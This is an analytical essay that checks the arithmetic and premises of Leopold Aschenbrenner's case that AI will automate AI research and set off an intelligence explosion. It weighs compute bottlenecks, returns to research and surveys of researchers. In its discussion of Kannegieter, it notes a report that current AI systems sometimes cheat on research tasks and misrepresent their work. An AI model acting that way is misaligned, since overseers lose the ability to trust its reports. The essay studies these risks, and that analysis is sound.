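# Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AI will automate AI research before most other work

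## What Aschenbrenner argued, with his arithmetic

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* online, a 165-page series of essays about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). In the second chapter, he argues that AI can transform the world before it takes over most human work, because it only has to take over one job, that of the AI researcher. AI systems would then improve AI much faster than people do, causing a sharp acceleration in AI progress known as an intelligence explosion.

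Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time the essays appeared, he had founded an investment firm that bets on advanced AI. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Axios warned readers that he was "not a disinterested party". According to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026), the firm became a hedge fund that managed more than $20 billion before losses on AI stocks forced an emergency sale in July 2026, and it still manages more than $10 billion. Because he has a financial stake in his forecasts, his numbers deserve checking.

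The first chapter extends the trend lines of AI progress to about 2027. The second, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, covers what happens next, and much of the urgency in the later chapters comes from it. The later chapters discuss building more chips and power plants, security at AI companies, control of systems smarter than people, rivalry with China, and a government AI project that Aschenbrenner expects in the United States by 2027 or 2028.

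The central idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Aschenbrenner opens his chapter with this passage, but his argument only requires a machine that is good at AI research.

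### The terms

Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the job of an expert who works remotely, including that of an AI researcher. It needs no body and may still be poor at some things. Superintelligence is AI vastly more capable than the best humans at cognitive work.

Aschenbrenner measures progress by the growth of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He counts that growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, half an OOM is about a factor of three, and five OOMs are a factor of 100,000. A new method that trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power counts as one OOM, as does a tenfold increase in physical computing power.

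In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter, he estimates that physical computing power grows by about 0.5 OOMs a year and that algorithmic progress adds about the same. His best evidence for the algorithmic figure comes from image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given performance fell by roughly 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021. The research group Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. He also counts gains from "unhobbling", which are much harder to quantify. Unhobbling is his word for removing a limitation that keeps a model from using abilities it already has, for instance by letting it reason step by step or giving it tools.

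He measures progress against the jump from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), two OpenAI language models that he likens to a preschooler and a smart high-school student. GPT-4's training took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computing power as GPT-2's, and better algorithms added one or two orders of magnitude (OOMs), for a combined gain of about five OOMs.

### The argument in four premises

The argument of the second chapter comes down to this:

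1. By about 2027, AI systems can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer.
2. The chips in service by then can run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers.
3. This workforce speeds up algorithmic progress at least tenfold, from about 0.5 OOMs a year to 5 or more.
4. Five OOMs amount to another jump the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from a system that already matches expert researchers.

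Aschenbrenner concludes that superintelligence could plausibly follow AGI in less than a year.

In premise 1, Aschenbrenner claims that AI research will be automated before most other work, mainly because AI researchers can do their whole job on a computer. Premise 3 is surprisingly modest. He compares a few hundred researchers at a leading lab with roughly a million times as much research effort, but expects only a tenfold gain because he accepts that limited computing power for experiments and harder-to-find ideas would offset most of the extra effort.

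Premise 4 is more questionable than it looks, because most of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came from bigger computers, whereas all five of the new OOMs would have to come from algorithms. The definition of effective compute makes the two interchangeable, but the record Aschenbrenner extrapolates from contains only one or two algorithmic OOMs over those four years.

### A hundred million researchers

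The calculation behind premise 2 is in a footnote and concerns inference, or running a trained model. Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word. Aschenbrenner uses tokens to estimate how many people's work a given number of chips could do.

He starts with tens of millions of chips, expressed as equivalents of Nvidia's A100, at a cost of $1 per chip per hour. In 2024 OpenAI charged about $0.03 per thousand tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. If price is a fair guide to cost, one chip produces 33,000 tokens an hour. The footnote does not give an exact number of chips, but 30 million reproduces his total:

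30 million chips × $1 per hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens per hour

He then supposes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour:

1 trillion tokens per hour ÷ 6,000 tokens per person-hour ≈ 167 million people

Aschenbrenner rounds this up to 200 million researchers who work day and night, then halves it to leave chips free for experiments, which gives the 100 million. Without the rounding, the result would be 83 million, or about 28 million with 10 million chips instead of 30 million.

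He also has to assume that a token from a 2027 model costs about as much as one from GPT-4 Turbo, although the newer model is far more capable. He justifies this with the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which a model's optimal size, and with it the cost of running the model, grows with the square root of the computing power used in training. Four OOMs of extra effective compute would therefore make a model two OOMs more expensive to run. But if two of the four OOMs came from better algorithms, and those algorithms also cut the cost of running the model by two OOMs, that cost would stay the same. Aschenbrenner grants that savings in training often, but not always, carry over to inference. He adds that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release.

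Aschenbrenner sets chips aside for experiments but none for paying customers, who are the reason companies build inference fleets.

### Trading copies for speed

Some research has to happen in sequence, so even a hundred million people couldn't do ten years of it in one year. Aschenbrenner therefore also considers how fast each copy could run. He borrows a rule from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), a forecast of language models at the end of the decade. Splitting a model's calculations over more chips produces each token sooner but uses the chips less efficiently, so an operator gives up k³ copies of a model to get one copy that runs k² times faster.

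With k = 5, 125 copies can be replaced by one copy running 25 times as fast. A model that started at five times human speed would then run at 125 times human speed. Aschenbrenner rounds this to 100 and says the fleet could run about a million researchers at that speed.

The figure of a million is too high. It presumably comes from dividing 100 million by 125, which gives 800,000. But a copy that already runs at five times human speed counts as five people in the 100 million, so there are only 20 million copies, and trading copies for speed leaves 160,000. At 125 times human speed, they do the work of 20 million people, a fifth of the original total. Steinhardt says explicitly that the speed-up cuts total output k-fold. A million researchers at 100 times human speed would do the work of 100 million, with no loss.

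The starting speed is also a problem. Aschenbrenner bases "five times human speed" on GPT-4 at its release, but Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at 370 words a minute in April 2023 and put human thought at 380, about the same speed. GPT-4 was five times as fast only if people think at 100 tokens a minute, rather than the roughly 500 that Steinhardt's figure implies. On Steinhardt's figure, k = 5 gives 25 times human speed. The rule itself is theoretical, and its derivation, *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, assumes that the connections between chips are never the limiting factor.

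Aschenbrenner also describes a way to speed up automated researchers without reducing the number of copies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times faster with similar scores on reasoning tests. If a few hundred people could find such a gain in a year, he reasons, automated researchers would find the next one quickly, and soon 100 million of them would be working at 100 times human speed, doing the labor of ten billion people. Because this workforce would be a result of the intelligence explosion, it can't serve as independent evidence that one would start.

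### How many tokens make a researcher?

Both calculations depend on the assumption that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. Aschenbrenner calls this figure a rough order of magnitude and supports it only by asking readers to consider their internal monologue. The obvious objection is that thinking is more than inner speech. A researcher who glances at a graph and sees that an experiment has gone wrong has done useful work, little of it in words. There is no particular reason why 100 tokens from a model should be equivalent to a minute of that work.

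One way around the objection is to leave out human thought and count the tokens that models use on tasks of known length. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) do this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher-day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

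Aschenbrenner's rate comes to 48,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, about a tenth of the benchmark figure and slightly below 50,000, the lowest value that Chan and colleagues consider.

Their method follows Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which contains two more conversion rates. One uses the same speed of thought as Steinhardt. The other uses GPT-5, which typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Here is what each rate does to Aschenbrenner's own supply of a trillion tokens an hour, or 24 trillion a day, before he sets half aside:

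| Source of the rate | Tokens per eight-hour day | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, internal monologue | 48,000 | 500 million |
| Epoch AI, speed of human thought | 240,000 | 100 million |
| Chan and colleagues, AI research benchmark | 500,000 | 48 million |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 on software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 3 to 30 million |

(The first row is higher than his 200 million because his researchers never sleep. Each does three eight-hour days in one.)

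All the measured rates are imperfect. The benchmark average, for example, records how many tokens models used in the time they had, and they might need a different number to match a good researcher. Still, the rates based on actual tasks all imply a lower headcount than Aschenbrenner's, which is probably too high by a factor of ten or more. His estimate of the token supply looks more accurate. He expected 24 trillion tokens a day from the chips of 2027, and Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI was already about 19 trillion in October 2025.

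The argument still holds with an error of this size. Chan and colleagues put the research staff of today's frontier companies in the thousands, so even 2 million automated researchers would be an enormous addition. OpenAI's 10 trillion daily tokens would amount to just 1,000 researchers only if a day of research took ten billion tokens, 20,000 times the benchmark figure. *Situational Awareness* says "the exact numbers don't matter that much", and this is mostly right about the headcount.

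It isn't entirely right, because a smaller workforce weakens premise 3. As an illustration, suppose the pace of research rises as a fixed power of research effort, though Aschenbrenner offers his tenfold speed-up as a cautious guess, not a formula. If a million times the effort gives ten times the pace, pace grows as the sixth root of effort. A workforce a tenth as large would give a speed-up of about 7, and one a hundredth as large a speed-up of about 5. A year would then bring 3.4 or 2.3 OOMs instead of 5. Both are still far above the historical rate but fall short of a decade of progress in a year.

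A much bigger uncertainty is whether the AI producing the tokens can do the job. Epoch AI limit their estimate to tasks that AI can already perform. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, and point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Aschenbrenner stipulates the ability by asking readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher behind many of the company's most important advances. Counting chips or tokens can't show whether AI can reach that level in research while it still falls short in most other work, which is the question in premise 1.

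## Can AI research be automated before most other work?

Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate AI research early because the job requires little besides a computer. AI researchers read papers, come up with ideas, write code to test them, interpret the results and start again. In *Situational Awareness* he calls this work "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things". He argues that an intelligence explosion can start without automating the fields that skeptics often cite as hard for AI, such as robotics, or biology, which requires laboratories and human trials.

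He also points out that some of the biggest advances of the last decade were simple. One example is the residual connection. A neural network passes data through a stack of layers, each of which transforms its input. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. Changing f(x) to f(x) + x in this way let researchers train much deeper networks. He reasons that if breakthroughs can be this simple, AI can make them too.

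AI companies have their own reasons to automate AI research first. Their researchers know the work well, so they have a good sense of how to train a model to do it, and success would speed up their work and put them ahead of competitors. Chan and colleagues expect early automation for similar reasons, and add that no one outside these companies has comparable data on how AI research is done.

Aschenbrenner expects automation to spread outward from AI research. When this begins, everyday services such as haircuts may be unchanged. He expects automated researchers to first remove the limitations that keep AI from doing other cognitive work. They would then solve robotics, which he considers mainly a problem of algorithms, though testing robots and building the first factories might take a few years. Science and technology would follow, with a century of research compressed into years, and finally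 the economy, which he thinks could grow by 30% a year or more.

Aschenbrenner argues in a footnote that if AI research is easier to automate than biology, an intelligence explosion could come before AI makes extreme biological threats possible, so the world would get no "bio warning shots". This doesn't quite follow, because someone building a weapon needs help with only one project. AI could therefore become dangerous in biology long before it can replace biologists.

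### Fewer skills, less training or fewer copies

The claim that AI research will be automated before most other work could mean that AI research requires fewer skills than the rest of the economy, that training an AI to do it takes less computing power, or that replacing the people who do it now takes fewer running copies of an AI. These claims are easy to confuse, and the evidence for each is different.

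Aschenbrenner argues that AI research takes fewer skills than physical work, but he gives no reason to think it takes fewer than accounting or contract law. His AGI can by definition do remote jobs in general, though he allows that the first AGIs might have gaps in fields other than AI research. His claim that AI research will be automated before other desk jobs therefore depends mostly on who adopts AI first. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, whereas he says regulation might keep AI from replacing lawyers and doctors even if it is better at their jobs.

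A formal version of the claim about training predates Aschenbrenner's essays. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents an economic model of the period in which AI goes from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. His best guess is that, with 2020 methods, training an AI that can do 20% of the tasks would take 10³² arithmetic operations, and training one that can do all of them would take 10³⁶. The gap is four OOMs of effective compute, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. The model then simulates how fast spending, better chips and better algorithms close the gap while AI speeds up research by taking over more of it.

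Davidson assumes that research and development (R&D) on AI software and chips is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it might already be doing 40% of those in R&D. This assumption has a modest effect. With it, the median time for AI to go from 20% to 100% of the economy's tasks falls from about four years to about three, and he ranks it fifth among the inputs that matter most for speed. Because the model takes this as an input, its results aren't evidence that R&D is easier to automate.

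The claim about copies is the most likely of the three to be true, though Aschenbrenner never makes it. A few million automated researchers would far outnumber the research staffs of the frontier companies, but the world has billions of workers, so people would still do nearly all of the world's work.

Davidson distinguishes between having an AI that can do a task and having enough copies to replace everyone who does it, but he finds that the number of copies is rarely the constraint. This is partly because his best guess for the computation needed to train AGI is so high, at 10³⁶ operations. A world with enough chips for that training run could run about 10 trillion copies. If AGI arrives with far less computing power, as Aschenbrenner expects, copies will be scarce at first and companies will have to choose which work to give them.

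### The last tenth of the job

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The rest still takes ten days, so the project goes ten times faster, and improving the automated part can't speed it up any further. If AI does only 70 days' worth, the cap is 100 ÷ 30, or about 3.3 times. In general, automating a share x of the work caps the speed-up at 1/(1 − x).

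Machines took over roughly 80% of what workers did in 1800, but growth did not explode. Instead, everyone ended up doing the remaining 20%. Aschenbrenner thinks economists are right to expect the same of AI in the economy as a whole. But his argument is about AI research alone, which he expects AI to automate completely.

The cap is strict only if every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In Davidson's model, plentiful AI labor on one task can partly make up for scarce human labor on another. For example, a team with too few people who can tell good ideas from bad ones could have AI test more of the ideas. Davidson therefore treats 1/(1 − x) as the minimum gain, provided that AI at least matches human output on the tasks it takes over. With his best guess for how well tasks substitute for each other, the maximum is the cube of that:

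| Share of work automated | Speed-up with fixed proportions | Davidson's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 37 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |

The maximum assumes unlimited AI labor and describes only the immediate boost, before new ideas become harder to find. Davidson himself calls the evidence on substitution only weakly relevant. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more pessimistic in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They point out that software libraries, and more recently language models, have already automated much of the programming in scientific research with only marginal benefits, as one would expect if research tasks substitute poorly for each other.

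Aschenbrenner's own timetable doesn't need much substitution. If the last part of the job turns out to be hard, he expects something like this:

- **2026–27:** AI almost replaces engineers but has blind spots elsewhere, and work goes 1.5 to 2 times faster.
- **2027–28:** AI automates more than 90% of research, and progress is at least 3 times faster.
- **2028–29:** Automation is complete, and progress is at least 10 times faster.

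A threefold speed-up at 90% automation is well below even the strict cap of ten. It is bolder to assume that the remaining 10% will take only a year or two longer to automate. Aschenbrenner thinks some more unhobbling or another generation of models would be enough, since AI has been improving so quickly. He adds that by the time AI matches people at the part of the job it does worst, it will be far better than they are at coding.

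But he doesn't say what the last 10% is, and the length of the delay depends on that. A better model might well finish it if it is more of the same kind of work, but if it is deciding which research is worth doing, progress in coding may be a poor guide to when AI will be able to do it. Chan and colleagues note that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much they would slow progress.

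### Does research take broad abilities?

Erdil and Barnett instead expect AI to automate much of the other work people do before it automates research. They argue that researchers need far more than abstract reasoning, since they also have to stay on track through long projects, work with other people, use complicated software and often handle equipment. An AI that can do all that could already do most ordinary jobs.

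Their main example is the medical scientist. They took 14 tasks from an occupational survey and judged that reasoning alone was enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The other eight included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. They then had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and again found a lot of work that requires physical presence or advanced computer use.

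This is a good argument against the idea that AI will automate science first and everything else afterward. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, because he already concedes that biology will be slow, and AI research doesn't require preparing tissue samples. But AI research does require managing long, untidy projects. AI was bad at this when the essay appeared, but has since improved a great deal. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023.

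Erdil and Barnett also argue that broad automation matters more than automating R&D. They estimate that R&D accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labor productivity since 1988, and that the country spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor for R&D. Even if AI companies would therefore earn most of their money by automating ordinary work, this wouldn't affect Aschenbrenner's argument, because a company can sell customer-service agents to the public and use the same model to improve its next one. Their point about the computing power that experiments need does threaten his conclusion, but it doesn't concern the order of automation.

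Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, makes an objection that applies more directly to AI research. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he points out that the AI systems that have most outperformed people, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in the board game Go, learned in closed worlds with a clear way to keep score. AI research is messier, because researchers explore data, develop intuitions and sometimes start a large training run on a hunch. When Lambert and his colleagues built a model called Tülu 3, a small dataset meant to teach it to follow instructions also made it better at math. He considers this a lucky find that no one could have reached by optimizing a score. He expects AI to be good at raising scores but doubts that this will produce ideas like the decision to train GPT-3.

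Chan and colleagues, however, list clear measures of success as one reason to expect early automation. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved, while a biologist may have to rely on slow, noisy and expensive experiments.

I'd put it down to the two sides describing different parts of the job.

An engineer who speeds up a piece of code can measure the gain within hours, whereas OpenAI could only find out whether training GPT-3 was a good decision after paying for the training. Residual connections are a mixed case, because they take one line to write and are easy to test, but someone had to think of trying them. If AI takes over the measurable work first, the last tenth of the job will be mostly what Lambert describes.

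Lambert's essay also predicted that people and AI would do AI research together for at least a few years, without an autonomous take-off. He has since become more guarded. Lambert (2026) introduced *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, a conversation with Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, by writing that both of them were very uncertain about where AI is heading.

### What AI researchers expect

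Surveys of AI researchers support the order Aschenbrenner predicts much better than his dates. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter 2024), a reply to Aschenbrenner published by Lawfare, cites average forecasts of a 50% chance that complex knowledge work such as AI research will be automated by 2060, with all human labor not reaching a 50% chance until the 2100s. Kannegieter uses these forecasts to argue that 2027 is far too early for AGI, but they also place the automation of AI research decades before that of the last human jobs.

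His other evidence is outdated. He wrote that language models can't reason, citing their trouble with five-digit arithmetic and a best score of 43% on a set of abstract puzzles. He also worried that a research system that makes up findings and builds on them would soon produce worthless results. That worry still applies, as Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

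More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people about how they expect AI research to be automated. The interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* took place in August and September 2025 and included 11 current or former researchers at frontier companies and nine academics. Seventeen of the 25 described a path on which AI first gets good at coding and then at AI research. One said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies.

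The sample can't show what the field as a whole believes. The interviewers invited 182 people, some because they had published on self-improving AI or because other participants recommended them. The reasons people gave are more useful than the counts. Ten mentioned the choice between using scarce computing power for research and selling it to customers. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, AI research could be automated first even if the same models could do many other jobs.

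Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, on a podcast in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median date is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. So even if AI research is automated before most other work, as Aschenbrenner argues, the intelligence explosion he predicts may not follow.

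### How much of the work AI does now

The best figures on automation so far come from Anthropic, and Chan and colleagues report two of them. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The difference between 80% and 26% shows how much of the job is left once AI writes the code. If the 26% took no time and the rest went no faster than before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the rest, so the actual gain could be larger. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is fast, but it doesn't show how quickly the rest will follow, since companies have good reason to hand over the easiest work first.

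Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at the less measurable parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work, or which next steps were worth taking. AI has also beaten human experts on a research problem in AI safety, and an automated system came up with an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference.

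But AI can't yet do the whole job. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

All this looks a lot like the first stage of Aschenbrenner's slower timetable, in which AI nearly replaces engineers but has blind spots elsewhere. He places the next stage, with more than 90% of research automated, in 2027 or 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can complete AI research projects that take people months.

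## Limited computing power and harder-to-find ideas

Even if AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, a hundred million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips. AI research takes experiments as well as ideas, and testing a new training method requires training a model with it. The automated researchers could therefore spend most of their time waiting for results. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls this limit on computing power probably the most important obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

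He thinks automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips:

- Many experiments can be small. Researchers usually test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took eight chips a few days to train. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by about five OOMs in four years, enough for 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year.
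- Careful researchers waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments should cut the computing power for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.
- Good intuition can replace an experiment. An intern at a leading lab told him that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because the results were already predictable. An AI trained on the outcomes of millions of experiments might predict far more of them, or judge a large training run from its first 1%.
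- Better methods free up chips. If a new method makes training ten times cheaper, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments.

Avoiding waste might supply most of the tenfold gain by itself, but the evidence for that is a few conversations. The Transformer is also a less helpful example than it seems, because a small-scale test would have shown only part of its value. Chan and colleagues note that it brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small gains otherwise.

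The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. If more research effort is so valuable, the tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers at universities should contribute more to algorithmic progress at the frontier, yet perhaps a thousand people at the leading labs produce most of it. Bradbury argues that the academics contribute so little because they don't have enough computing power.

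Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of the academics are comparable to lab researchers, and that until recently most of them didn't work on language models. Those who do can't see what the labs have learned, so they often don't know which problems matter or whether their method beats a well-tuned alternative. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumored to have far more compute for experiments than OpenAI, yet didn't seem to be making much faster algorithmic progress.

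Given these replies, academia is a poor test of what automated researchers could do. This weakens Bradbury's argument, but chips could still be the constraint. Some of the knowledge academics lack also came from large experiments that only the labs could afford.

### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, research runs into a ceiling no matter how many researchers join. With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula is:

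research input = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is experiment compute and L is research labor, and both start at 1. If K stays at 1 and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1 + 1/L), which never exceeds 2, so even unlimited labor at most doubles research input. At σ = 0.8 the ceiling is 2⁴, or 16, and a millionfold increase in labor raises research input to about 14. Research input can grow tenfold only if σ is roughly 0.77 or more. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* analyzes a case equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which even unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up software progress only about 30 times.

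Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips, the size of their shift toward chips shows how easily chips replace people.

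Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, it was 2.58, which makes researchers and chips good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was −0.10. Those models grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than salaries, even though computing power got cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

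Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their number of near-frontier experiments depends on exactly this ratio, so the assumption keeps it constant in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

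The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, better methods don't free up chips the way Aschenbrenner describes. A tenfold efficiency gain cuts the compute each experiment needs to a tenth, but it also lets the company train a model with ten times the effective compute, and experiments then have to be ten times bigger to keep up. Small experiments would help only if researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from them. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to work on this early. Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation is plausible, since researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but they consider the question open.

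Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues suggest ways to settle it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Ideally, AI companies would give research teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labor instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

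### When does progress feed on itself?

Aschenbrenner accepts that even with plenty of chips, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A leading lab might need thousands of researchers in four years to keep up the pace that hundreds sustain now. But automation could supply the equivalent of 100 million researchers, and he argues that it would be an odd coincidence if this added just enough effort to keep progress steady.

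It is harder to say whether the faster pace would last. Chan and colleagues use a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how efficiently it uses computing power, and dA/dt is how fast A grows.
- E is research effort, counted in effective researchers.
- λ (lambda) is the benefit of extra effort. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
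- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, constant effort keeps software growing at a constant percentage rate. Above 0, that rate falls as software improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. The growth rate is then k^λ × A^(λ−β). Doubling A multiplies the contribution of research effort by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas 2^β times harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. As A increases, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

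The same formula can be used to estimate r from history. If software improved at a steady rate while people did the research, E^λ must have grown as fast as A^β. So r equals the OOMs of software progress divided by the OOMs of extra effort. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improved 100-fold (two OOMs) in four years, while a leading lab grew from tens of researchers to hundreds (one OOM). This gives an r of about 2.

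Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected in 2024 that Aschenbrenner had overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress, and that the true rate would not lead to an explosion. The rate matters because at 0.25 OOMs a year instead of 0.5, the same effort would have brought only tenfold progress, and r would be 1. But later estimates support Aschenbrenner's figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, which range from just under threefold to fourfold a year, or about 0.45 to 0.6 OOMs. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate of about 0.8 OOMs a year.

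Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r more carefully, using the number of published papers to represent research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values below 1, at which progress would slow over time.

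Chan and colleagues then calculated how fast progress would accelerate, using the averages over the three fields, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of software quality makes growth 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today.

This calculation is cautious in that it starts at today's pace and leaves out any initial jump from millions of new researchers. But it depends on the difference between λ and β, which is much harder to estimate from the data than their ratio. Ho and Whitfill themselves consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but lengthens the 17 months to about 32.

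In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated AI progress with a fixed stock of chips. They concluded that overall progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as its recent pace, and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a major change of paradigm. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so Aschenbrenner's ten years of algorithmic progress in one year would be a fivefold speed-up by their measure, well within their range.

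### What could make r wrong

The biggest problem with these estimates is that experiment compute grew alongside the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from the extra chips. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of chips would barely grow.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes to computing power and one-third to people. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, adding only researchers brings a third of the returns from adding both. An r of 1.2 to 1.9 then falls to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the feedback loop dies out. It dies out even sooner if researchers and experiments are strong complements.

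Aschenbrenner's rough estimate has the same problem, because he counts researchers and ignores chips. At his own rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, computing power would have grown 100-fold in those four years. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, total research input grows 46-fold instead of tenfold. This lowers r from 2 to 1.2 and reduces the returns to researchers alone to 0.4.

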